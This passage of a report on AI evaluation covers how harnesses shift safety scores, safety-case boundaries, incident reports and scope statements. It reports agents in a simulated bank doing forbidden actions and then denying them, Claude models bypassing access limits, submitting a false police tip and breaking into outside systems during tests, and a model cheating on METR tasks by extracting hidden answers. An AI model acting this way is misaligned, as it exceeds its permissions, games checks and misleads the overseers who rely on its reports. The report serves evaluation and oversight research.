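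| Sycophancy | Not adopting an opinion because the user holds it | 500 | +0.4 points |

The 7.3-point loss is an average over questions, so the two larger benchmarks count for more. Weighting each benchmark equally would give a loss of a little under five points. Neither average is more correct, and a developer should look at the row closest to its own product.

The near-zero average for the critic harness also hides a large drop in accuracy on some BBQ questions. These questions describe a situation involving two people and ask, for example, which of them did something wrong. If the passage doesn't give the answer, the correct reply is that nobody can tell. With the critic, models' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on these unanswerable questions but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage did answer. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the number of steps the same and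 made the reviewer's instructions about bias stricter. Models then said more often that they couldn't tell, even though the passage gave the answer. A company that tested only the unanswerable questions would have missed this problem and concluded that the critic simply improved accuracy.

### When the harness loses the answer options

Much of the map-reduce loss came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and when a model split such a question into sub-questions, it usually left out the options. The copies of the model working on the sub-questions therefore answered without seeing them. The final step did see the options and had to match the copies' free-form answers to one of them.

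Gringras tested this explanation by giving the options back to every copy, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. Across five models, 85.4% of answers were safe when the questions were asked directly, 68.1% in map-reduce, and 78.4% in map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, but the share was 91% for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The repaired version also told the copies to consider the options, so that instruction could account for part of the recovery.

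A question's format can change a safety score even when no harness splits the question up. In another experiment, Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Own words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
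| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

These differences of about 5 to 20 points come partly from how the answers were measured. A simple program read the multiple-choice answers, while another AI model scored the free answers, and the two methods can give different results for the same behaviour. The tasks also differ, because multiple choice shows the model a flattering option that it has to reject and might never produce when writing freely. So the 99.2% on BBQ does not mean that removing the options made the models less biased, and the 94.3% is not their true level of bias.

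Free answers scored higher on TruthfulQA and BBQ, but map-reduce scored lower even though it had the model write free answers halfway through. This is probably because map-reduce still had to end with one of the original options. A free answer that a judge would have accepted can lead to the wrong option.

The 7.3-point loss is real for anyone who puts multiple-choice questions through this harness, but it is a poor estimate of the extra harm in an ordinary chatbot, whose users rarely supply lettered options. Losing other context could still be dangerous in a chatbot. For example, if a medical assistant splits up a question about a drug and the patient's allergy doesn't reach the part that checks the dose, the advice may be worse regardless of the scoring method.

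Harnesses with the same name can also differ in whether every copy of the model sees the original question. In the map-reduce design from LangChain, a widely used toolkit, every copy does. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points in LangChain's version and 28 points in the one Gringras built. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to show that "tested in a map-reduce harness" is too vague a description for a safety result.

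### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but it changed the scores of two models far more. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of questions when asked directly and on 32.2% in map-reduce. On the same questions, Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. A company that relied on the average would have badly misjudged the effect on either model.

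The harness also removed most of the difference between models. The five models with usable results scored between 11.0% and 49.0% when asked directly, but four of them scored between 29.8% and 33.4% in map-reduce.

One possible explanation is that splitting the question sometimes hid the user's opinions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. When Llama 4 left them out, it resisted on 35.8% of questions, compared with 12.4% when it included them. For Opus, the figures were 46.0% and 18.7%. If hiding the opinions helped, part of this effect is a real change in behaviour, because the answer depends less on what the user wants to hear. But Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions on which a model repeated the opinions may have been harder.

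Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for this study and was also one of the models tested. Excluding its test results reduces the average map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result does not depend on that model. The study covers bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusals, and its results may not apply to hacking or deception.

### The same weights with different instructions

A smaller Oxford study, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026), changed only the standing instructions. It gave 15 medical, legal and technical requests to each of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set was a plain chatbot prompt. The others told the model to ask for missing details first, to propose a plan and wait for approval,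 or to state its assumptions and doubts and suggest ways to check the answer.

Two people who did not know which instructions had produced each transcript scored the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they helped the user check them. On requests with missing details, Claude averaged 0.42 with the plain prompt and scored 2 on all 12 transcripts with the instructions about checking. Llama 4 Scout did best with the plain prompt. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets of instructions, so it seems not to have responded to them on this measure. The paper calls GPT-4o "saturated", which suggests that it had no room to improve, but 0.33 is close to the bottom of the scale.

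With 12 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, the study can detect a change as large as Claude's but could easily miss a small one. It also measures only one aspect of safety, which is whether the model helps users check an answer. Claude's gain comes partly from following instructions, since the prompt asked for the behavior the coders were scoring.

Even so, the result contradicts the paper's proposed rule that evidence from a narrow test sets an upper bound on how well a wider system will do. Adding instructions raised Claude's score from 0.42 with the plain prompt to 2.00. Llama 4's gain in map-reduce is another counterexample. Testing the model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the wider system will do.

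### Conduct rules in a simulated bank

Unlike the studies by Gringras and by Vishwarupe and colleagues, which scored what models wrote, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, November 2026) scored what agents did. It tested four open-weight models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank, where they could refund fees, cancel loans and transfer money. Each model ran all 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for 3,120 conversations. An agent handled a case correctly if it broke none of the bank's rules and did everything a permitted request required.

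| Harness | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow that looks up the facts first | 91.7% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Agent that chooses its own steps, with the full rulebook | 89.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| … with a search tool instead of the rulebook | 82.1% | 87.8% | 87.3% |
| … with a long customer history added | 88.5% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| … with a second copy of the model approving actions | 93.6% | 89.7% | 92.1% |

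Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst with the search tool. Its spread of 11.5 points is 18 cases out of 156. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. The test of whether harnesses affect some models more than others gave p = 0.07, so the contrast between these two models could be due to chance.

The reviewer cut the share of cases with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agents refuse more permitted requests. It was important to count wrongful refusals as well as violations, because an agent that refuses everything never breaks a prohibition. The reviewer did not reduce one common error, cancelling a loan after the 14-day limit, probably because it was a copy of the same model and miscounted the days in the same way. Ordinary code that counts days would be a better safeguard for that rule.

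In about a quarter of the cases with a violation, the agent carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then said it could not cancel because the deadline had passed. Anyone checking only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. A safety test of an agent therefore needs the log of its actions as well as its messages.

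The experiment may have encouraged these denials, because the customer's second message followed a script that assumed a refusal and asked for an exception, even when the agent had already done what the customer wanted. The models were also of moderate size and ran with reasoning switched off, and stronger ones may count days correctly. Seven of the 11 groups of rules were so easy that the models almost always followed them, except with the search tool, so results on those groups could differ little between harnesses. Huyut works for a bank, and the results are most relevant to banks that have to run models on their own premises.

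### Three tests and the claims they support

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model's score can't establish that a product is safe, and O'Keefe is right that changing a model can make products safer. A developer can account for both points by running three separate tests.

| Test | What the tester does | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The model without safeguards | Switches off filters and tries hard to get the model's best performance | The model can do at least this much |
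| The safeguards | Sends harmful requests, disguised versions of them, and harmless requests that resemble them | The safeguards stop this share of these attacks, and block this share of legitimate requests |
| The deployed configuration | Uses the product as customers get it, with its harness, filters and any backup model, and logs its actions | Users encounter this behaviour in this setting |

The deployed configuration needs its own test because nobody can reliably calculate its result from separate tests of the model and the safeguards. Suppose a model without safeguards completes 80% of a set of harmful tasks, and a filter blocks 95% of requests for them. Multiplying 80% by the 5% of requests that get through gives 4%, which assumes that everyone asks once and that the filter misses easy and hard tasks equally often. But someone who rewords a request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting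 at least one past the filter, if the attempts are independent. If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to 14%. Only a test that includes the account rules, and people trying to evade them, can show whether the risk is closer to 4% or much higher.

Anthropic already separates much of this work. It assessed the risks of the 5.1 pair on Mythos, which has the more permissive safeguards, and described Fable's filters separately. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines the card for the 5.2 pair, which has separate chapters for cyber capability, safeguards and the safety of agents. Mythos still has some safeguards, though, so a reader who wants to know the model's full ability should check which ones were active in each test.

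Treating a test of the model as a description of the product can make the product look more dangerous or more reliable than it is. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is a strong reason to put safeguards on Fable, but it does not mean that any Fable subscriber can get that help. A bank that chose Qwen because it handled 93.6% of cases correctly with a reviewer, then deployed it with only a search tool, would mishandle more than twice as many cases as it expected.

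Treating a deployed system's test result as the model's can hide what the model is able to do. If Fable fails a hacking test, a filter may have blocked the request or an older model may have answered it. A forecaster who took that failure as the model's limit would underestimate the next release. A company would make a worse mistake if it published the model's weights because the filtered product had seemed harmless.

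The result of a safeguard test depends on how much effort went into breaking the safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) for Fable 5.1. That is useful to know about Fable, but it doesn't show what someone could do with stolen weights. Block rates can also mislead if they don't separate harmful from harmless requests. The block rate of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions is an average over all users, and a biologist may have run into the filter far more often. The later cut of about 85% in biology blocks doesn't show how many additional dangerous requests got through.

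Which of the three tests need repeating depends on what changed in the product. New weights make all three out of date. A new harness requires a fresh test of the deployed configuration, and of the model too if the harness might bring out abilities that the old one did not. After Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, its earlier tests of the model's biology capabilities were still valid, but any June figure for the share of biology requests that Fable blocked was out of date.

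## Setting the scope of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Several dangerous industries use safety cases as the standard way to argue from test results to a decision about whether to release a product, since the results alone don't settle it.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how their use spread in Britain to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists aviation and self-driving cars among the other users. With safety cases, a regulator sets goals instead of prescribing designs,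 and the operator has to argue that its design meets them. The reasoning is that the people who run a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules would lag behind it.

A safety case begins by defining the system, its use and its surroundings because the dangers depend on all three. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the best protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they approach. Even a good safety case for the factory would therefore do little to show that the robot is safe in the care home.

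### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case has a main claim, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, evidence for those claims, and assumptions. The developer bears the burden of proof. In Buhl and colleagues' account, everyone treats the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

A safety case offers evidence for its claims but takes its assumptions as given. Each assumption is about something that the author has left outside the system boundary and that someone else has to make true. For example, a case that assumes customers keep their passwords secret leaves the customers' conduct outside the boundary. If the company requires a physical security key and tests whether a stolen password alone is enough to log in, it turns part of that assumption into a claim and moves the boundary outwards.

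Suppose a vendor sells a coding assistant that fixes bugs. It works on a copy of the customer's code in a container, a sealed-off workspace on a server, with no network connection. A developer reviews each change before it goes into the product. The vendor's main claim is that, over the next 12 months, the assistant is very unlikely to cause serious harm to anyone outside the customer's company. It could cause such harm by attacking other computers directly or by putting a dangerous fault into software the customer ships.

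| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the assistant can't reach other computers | Every test connection from inside the container failed | Customers leave the network off |
| Break-ins: it couldn't break into a defended network if it reached one | It failed all 50 attempts on practice networks in the vendor's harness | Nobody runs the model in a much better harness |
| Review: dangerous faults don't reach the shipped product | Reviewers in a trial caught nearly all the ordinary mistakes planted in the code | A developer has time to read every change |
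| Instructions: outsiders can't tell it what to do | It reads only the customer's files | No outsider wrote anything in those files |

Either the isolation claim or the break-in claim would be enough to guard against a direct attack. The review claim depends on the instructions claim, because the trial used ordinary mistakes, and a fault that an outsider has told the assistant to hide would be harder to spot.

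Now a customer switches on internet access so that the assistant can read documentation. The isolation claim fails. The instructions claim also fails, because a web page can contain text written to redirect an AI agent, and without it the review claim loses support. The break-in claim gets weaker, since the assistant can now download attack tools that it lacked in the test. Even if that claim is still true, it covers only break-ins, and an assistant with internet access could submit false information through an ordinary web form without hacking skill. The model has not changed and the main claim may still be true, but the vendor no longer has a case for it.

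Suppose instead that the network stays off and a much better harness appears. The break-in claim fails, while the isolation and instructions claims still hold if the new harness runs in the same container. The review claim needs to be reassessed, because the same reviewers may now have three times as many changes to check. The defence against direct attack still holds because of the isolation.

If the customer makes both changes, neither defence against a break-in is left. The vendor has to check the changes together, because comparing each one separately with the original product would show one of the two defences still at least partly in place.

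### Why an inability claim has to cover the best plausible harness

The break-in claim is an example of an inability argument, meaning an argument that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as one of four types of safety argument for advanced AI, and later researchers built on its framework.

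The developer first asks a red team, people who act as attackers, to list ways of causing a catastrophe. The red team then designs safer "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those plans could also do. The developer trains the model on demonstrations of the tasks and checks that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the model will keep failing throughout the period of use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

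Harnesses make the last two steps difficult. The claim covers every realistic setting, and users can choose a harness after the tests are over. If a user builds a harness in which the model succeeds, the claim was too broad, because the model already had that ability when it was tested. Fifty failures in the vendor's harness support only the narrower claim that the model fails in that harness.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team is unlikely to find the best harness for a task. They suggest showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when someone tells it where the flaw is, a somewhat better harness is unlikely to let it attack a whole network on its own. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in harnesses and prompts, and the developer has to prepare a new case once actual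 progress exceeds that allowance.

It is hard to know how large that allowance should be. One based on the average pace of progress could be far too small for a jump like the one Claude Opus 5 apparently made on the ARC-AGI-3 games with NVIDIA's agent system.

The word "plausible" limits the task. The developer has to specify which misusers it means and how much skill, money and motivation they have. A developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model when a better harness appears, so its margin has to cover whatever people build for as long as they keep copies.

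The number of attempts matters as well. If the coding assistant succeeds in 1% of break-in attempts, it still has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A thousand attempts by users would then produce about ten successes. McDermid and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about how strong an inability argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works inside.

### Starting from the model or from the whole system

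Clymer and colleagues explain their four types of argument by asking why someone won't steal a diamond. The person might be an infant (inability), be in jail (control), or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service might vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, control means safeguards would stop a capable system, trustworthiness means the system reliably behaves as intended, and deference means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

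They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to need the other arguments as models improved. This has begun to happen. After its findings about Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic can't base a safety case about known chemical or biological weapons on inability. A control argument has to cover the filters, the monitoring and the staff who respond to alerts, so the system boundary has to widen as models get stronger.

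Habli's group at the University of York starts with the wide boundary. Its BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, has four parts:

- an ethics argument, which weighs safety against other values such as fairness and people's autonomy
- a system safety argument, which covers the wider system and its human oversight
- an argument about any model trained for a specific purpose
- an argument about any general-purpose model, including its dangerous capabilities and guardrails

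Habli and colleagues illustrate the connections with an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One danger is that it recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Doctors can identify that danger, and engineers can train the model to avoid it by penalising such recommendations. A safety case that covered only the model's average accuracy could leave out this connection between the clinical danger and the model's training.

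Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. A model that explains how to make one can cause harm this way only if someone with hostile intentions and the necessary materials uses it. They argue that even the idea of a "dangerous capability" includes assumptions about society, and that the safety case should state them.

The best reason to start from the model is that the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar problem with a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel or a single one to the rear axle, and anyone assessing the motor on its own has to consider every arrangement. They conclude that it is easier to analyse an actual design. But a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Its developer has to decide on release before most of those uses exist, and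 a sound inability argument covers all of them.

The two approaches overlap. The first step in the framework by Clymer and colleagues is to define the "macrosystem", which includes the models, ordinary software and people such as reviewers of flagged outputs. The BIG argument also allows for evidence about a general-purpose model. Only the company that sells a product knows the setting where it will be used, so that company should start from the whole system. A model developer can reasonably start from the model if it lists its assumptions about harnesses, safeguards and users, so that companies building on the model can check whether those assumptions hold for them.

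### What Anthropic's risk reports include

Anthropic has published several documents that work much like safety cases. One of them, the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), argues that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report excludes dangers in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. It also excludes sycophancy and code written to pass a test without solving the problem.

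*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the sabotage risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". This assessment excludes serious misuse, which is reasonable because Anthropic's main safety policy already dealt with it. But a reader who took "very low" to include the risk of criminals using Claude would have misunderstood the result.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) considers a model with powerful access inside an organisation. Anthropic was concerned that such a model might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. This boundary includes Anthropic's own use of its model, which a safety case about public release could leave out.

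Three days later, Anthropic narrowed two statements in the report. It clarified that certain passages were about risks from failures similar to those already found in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. It also clarified that the red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A test of one component might show that it flags suspicious actions without showing that anyone reads the flags in time. Anthropic recorded both corrections in a list of changes at the front of the report.

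### Harm before release and inside the company

A safety case that begins at public release leaves out earlier testing and the developer's own use of the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes harm that occurred in these settings. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

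IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a homicide tip through a police department's form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Submitting the form required no hacking ability, so an argument that the model is unable to carry out cyberattacks would not have covered it.

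Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported over the summer. It still cut off live web access for internal evaluations in response, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the summer incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems on four occasions during hacking tests. They happened because Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude was also running without the cyber safeguards that released models have.

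Anthropic's first search for such incidents was too narrow. It covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, which included the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

A rate of four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, would be a poor estimate of the danger. The first stage of the scan found signs of possible internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and most of the others probably gave Claude no opportunity to reach a real system.

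Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far higher rate in tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This shows that a test can be riskier than the released product, but the rate applies to hacking challenges under those conditions, so a customer can't use it to estimate how often Fable would do the same.

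*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends an outer barrier that stays in force when evaluators relax the controls inside it. This is because evaluators may switch off safeguards to see what a model would do without them, and a newly trained model may have unexpected abilities. An agent that fails at first also keeps looking for another route to its goal, which may lead out of the test. An independent check should confirm that the barrier works, for example by using a record of network traffic to see whether it blocked a test connection. Such a check might well have revealed the configuration mistake before Claude started.

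Even a safety case that includes internal use can exclude minor harm. The threat in the April update was tampering that could make a later disaster more likely, and a false police tip is much less serious. Anthropic's safety case would need separate claims about testing, with their own evidence and controls, to cover such actions.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the boundary should extend further back to include decisions made during development. They say aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the dangers throughout the design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They think safety cases for frontier AI rely too much on failing to find problems just before release. The criticism is fair, but Clymer and colleagues' framework includes internal deployment, such as testing a model in a less secure environment, so it could have covered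 some of the 2026 incidents.

### Model and system in the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

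A system's provider has extensive duties if the system is "high-risk", a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. These duties include risk management, human oversight and an assessment before sale. A company that does both jobs has both sets of duties.

Some risks of the complete coding assistant can go unassessed under either set of rules. Fixing bugs is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor doesn't have to carry out the Act's risk management for the complete product. The model's provider has to assess systemic risks, but it may never see this vendor's harness or know that a customer has turned on internet access. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if it trains the model further with more than a third of the original training compute. Building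 a harness involves no training, so it doesn't make the vendor the provider of a new model. Other laws, such as those on product liability, may still apply.

Testing and internal use can also fall outside the Act. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not planned tests in real-world conditions. Its introductory text says the duties for models should not apply to a company's purely internal use if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The duty to assess systemic risks from the most capable models covers risks from development, but a false police tip is far too small to count as a systemic risk.

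Regulators can also be responsible for a system without being able to assess all of it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of maritime agencies, which would be responsible for an AI that plans ships' voyages but have neither the legal power nor the capacity to assess the general-purpose model inside it.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies should check the current text before relying on the original dates.

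### Whether anyone can check a wide safety case

A safety case that includes the model, every harness, the staff, the customers and the years before release might never be finished and might be impossible to check. Experience in other industries supports this worry. Habli and colleagues cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan as a warning that a safety case can turn into a paperwork exercise. They also acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

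If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues treats a risk of one in ten million per year as unacceptable for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Twenty claims at 99% are far too uncertain to support a target like that.

A narrower boundary doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the author relabels 15 of the 20 claims as assumptions, the remaining five have a 95% chance of all being true, but the product is no safer. Independent defences do help. If a filter and a human reviewer each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Two copies of the same model would give much less protection, because they may make the same mistakes.

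Several methods make a wide case easier to handle. Clymer and colleagues divide the whole system into subsystems, assess each one and then look for dangerous interactions between them. Lu suggests that organisations sharing a test environment could reuse evidence about its controls and check only what differs in their own tests. If a case has an expiry condition, like the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, its author doesn't have to predict harnesses many years ahead.

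Reviewers also need a reason to look for faults. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that asking researchers to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning, even though it makes them state their assumptions. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case" for the regulator to read alongside the developer's case. McDermid and colleagues think this could have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. That is a reason for caution, but frontier developers have a strong commercial interest in releasing their models, so paying someone to argue the other side seems worth trying.

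No safety case can include everything, but that doesn't justify leaving out a part that could easily overturn the main claim. For the coding assistant, the vendor should at least bring the network setting inside the boundary. It can build the assistant to stop working when the network is on, and test that it does. The vendor has less control over whether a customer's developers have time to read every change, so the case may have to assume that they do. If so, the customer needs to know about that assumption before buying.

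## Writing a scope statement and checking someone else's claim

A vendor can put that kind of assumption into a scope statement, a short record published with the result. The statement lists what the result counts, what it leaves out and which configurations it covers. A reader can also use it to check a claim without repeating the test.

In this invented example, a software company announces, "AI agent completes a week's work for $5". The work is matching a firm's supplier invoices for one quarter to its payments and explaining every difference. A bookkeeper needs about 40 hours for this, which costs $2,400 at $60 an hour, so the agent seems to be 480 times cheaper.

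### The fields

The company tested its agent on ten of these jobs. The table gives its scope statement and, for each entry, the mistake a reader could easily make if that entry were missing.

| Field | Entry for the $5 claim | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In at least one of four attempts, the agent produces a reconciliation that an accountant accepts | The agent can do any job that takes a week |
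| Model version and date | The provider's exact model identifier; tested 12–14 October 2026 | The model now on sale under that name would do equally well |
| Harness | The company's own, with a limit of 200 steps and automatic summaries of older steps | The model would do this in any software |
| Tools and settings | Spreadsheet editor and file search, no web access, high reasoning effort | The default settings are enough |
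| Attempts and selection | Four attempts per job; the accountant checked all four and kept the best | The agent succeeded first time |
| Costs counted and omitted | Counted: model charges of $5 per attempt. Omitted: all wages, and the cost of building the harness | $5 is the whole bill |
| Human roles | A bookkeeper sorted the files (5 hours per job) and an accountant checked every attempt (2 hours each) | Nobody else worked on the job |
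| Safeguards | Off: the agent could change any file without approval | Customers get a version that works without interruptions |
| Task set | Ten jobs from three customers; engineers had tuned the harness on two of them | All the jobs were new to the agent's builders |
| Reruns | None | A second trial would give the same result |
| Configurations covered | This model and harness, with approvals off | The result applies to every plan the company sells |

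The claim goes first because it determines what detail the other entries need. The date is useful even with an exact model identifier, because a provider can change its filters or servers without changing the model.

An entry can be "none" or "not measured". Vishwarupe and colleagues accept "not measured" in their reporting template because it narrows the claim honestly. In this example, the agent completed six of the ten jobs, but the entry for reruns is "none", so it might have completed five or seven on another day. Ten jobs are also a small sample. Even if the company had picked them at random, the success rate on all such jobs could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

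With these entries, the company can replace its headline with an accurate sentence:

> In October 2026, our agent completed six of ten week-long bookkeeping jobs to an accountant's satisfaction. We gave it sorted files and four attempts at each job. Each attempt cost $5 in model charges, and people spent 130 hours sorting files and checking the results.

The agent still saved a good deal of work. If bookkeepers finish the other four jobs from the sorted files, each takes another 35 hours, bringing the total to 270 hours, compared with 400 for doing all ten by hand. The bill falls from $24,000 to $16,400, including $200 of model charges. A fair headline would be "AI agent cuts bookkeeping costs by about a third in ten-job trial".

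### When the treatment of some runs decides the result

The entry on attempts should also cover any runs that the evaluator threw out or reclassified. In June 2026, the handling of such runs changed a result by a factor of more than 20. METR was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

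| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Assuming a 40-hour work week, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about a day and a half under the standard method, but nearly seven weeks if cheating counts as success. Someone could therefore claim that the model can or can't do a week's work by choosing how to count cheating.

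Counting a cheating run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR without data on several especially informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. The harness may also have affected the cheating, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats.

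METR published all three estimates and said it considered none of them robust measurements. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. Averaging the three estimates would make no sense because they use different definitions of success. If a report has room for only one, 11.3 hours is the best choice because it follows METR's existing standard rule for cheating, but the report should also give the interval and mention the rule.

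### What existing rules require

Several groups have written reporting rules that cover parts of a scope statement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes a "Harness Card" with seven groups of fields. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an "alignment profile" with six rows, the last of which is a scope-of-claim statement. An author who wants to write "model M is aligned" has to narrow the claim to how M scored on named measures, in one harness and one setting.

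*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a 28-criterion standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for published studies that test a named language model. ARC Prize's testing policy, by contrast, binds only ARC Prize.

| Rule | Main requirements | Main omissions |
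|---|---|---|
| Harness Card | Step and time limits, network access, tools, handling of old history, retry rules, points where a person must approve an action | Cost, number of attempts, most human labour |
| Alignment profile | Level of the claim, evidence at each level, harness, users and oversight, scope of the claim | Cost, number of attempts, reruns |
| ARC Prize's policy | Label for the harness, declared tools, cost at retail prices | Reruns: ARC Prize uses a single run |
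| STREAM | Exact model version, active safeguards, number of runs, human comparison, results that would disprove the conclusion | Cost, attacks by red teams, experiments on how much a model helps people |
| VERSIO-AI | Exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools, harness, number of runs | Cost, human labour, safeguards |

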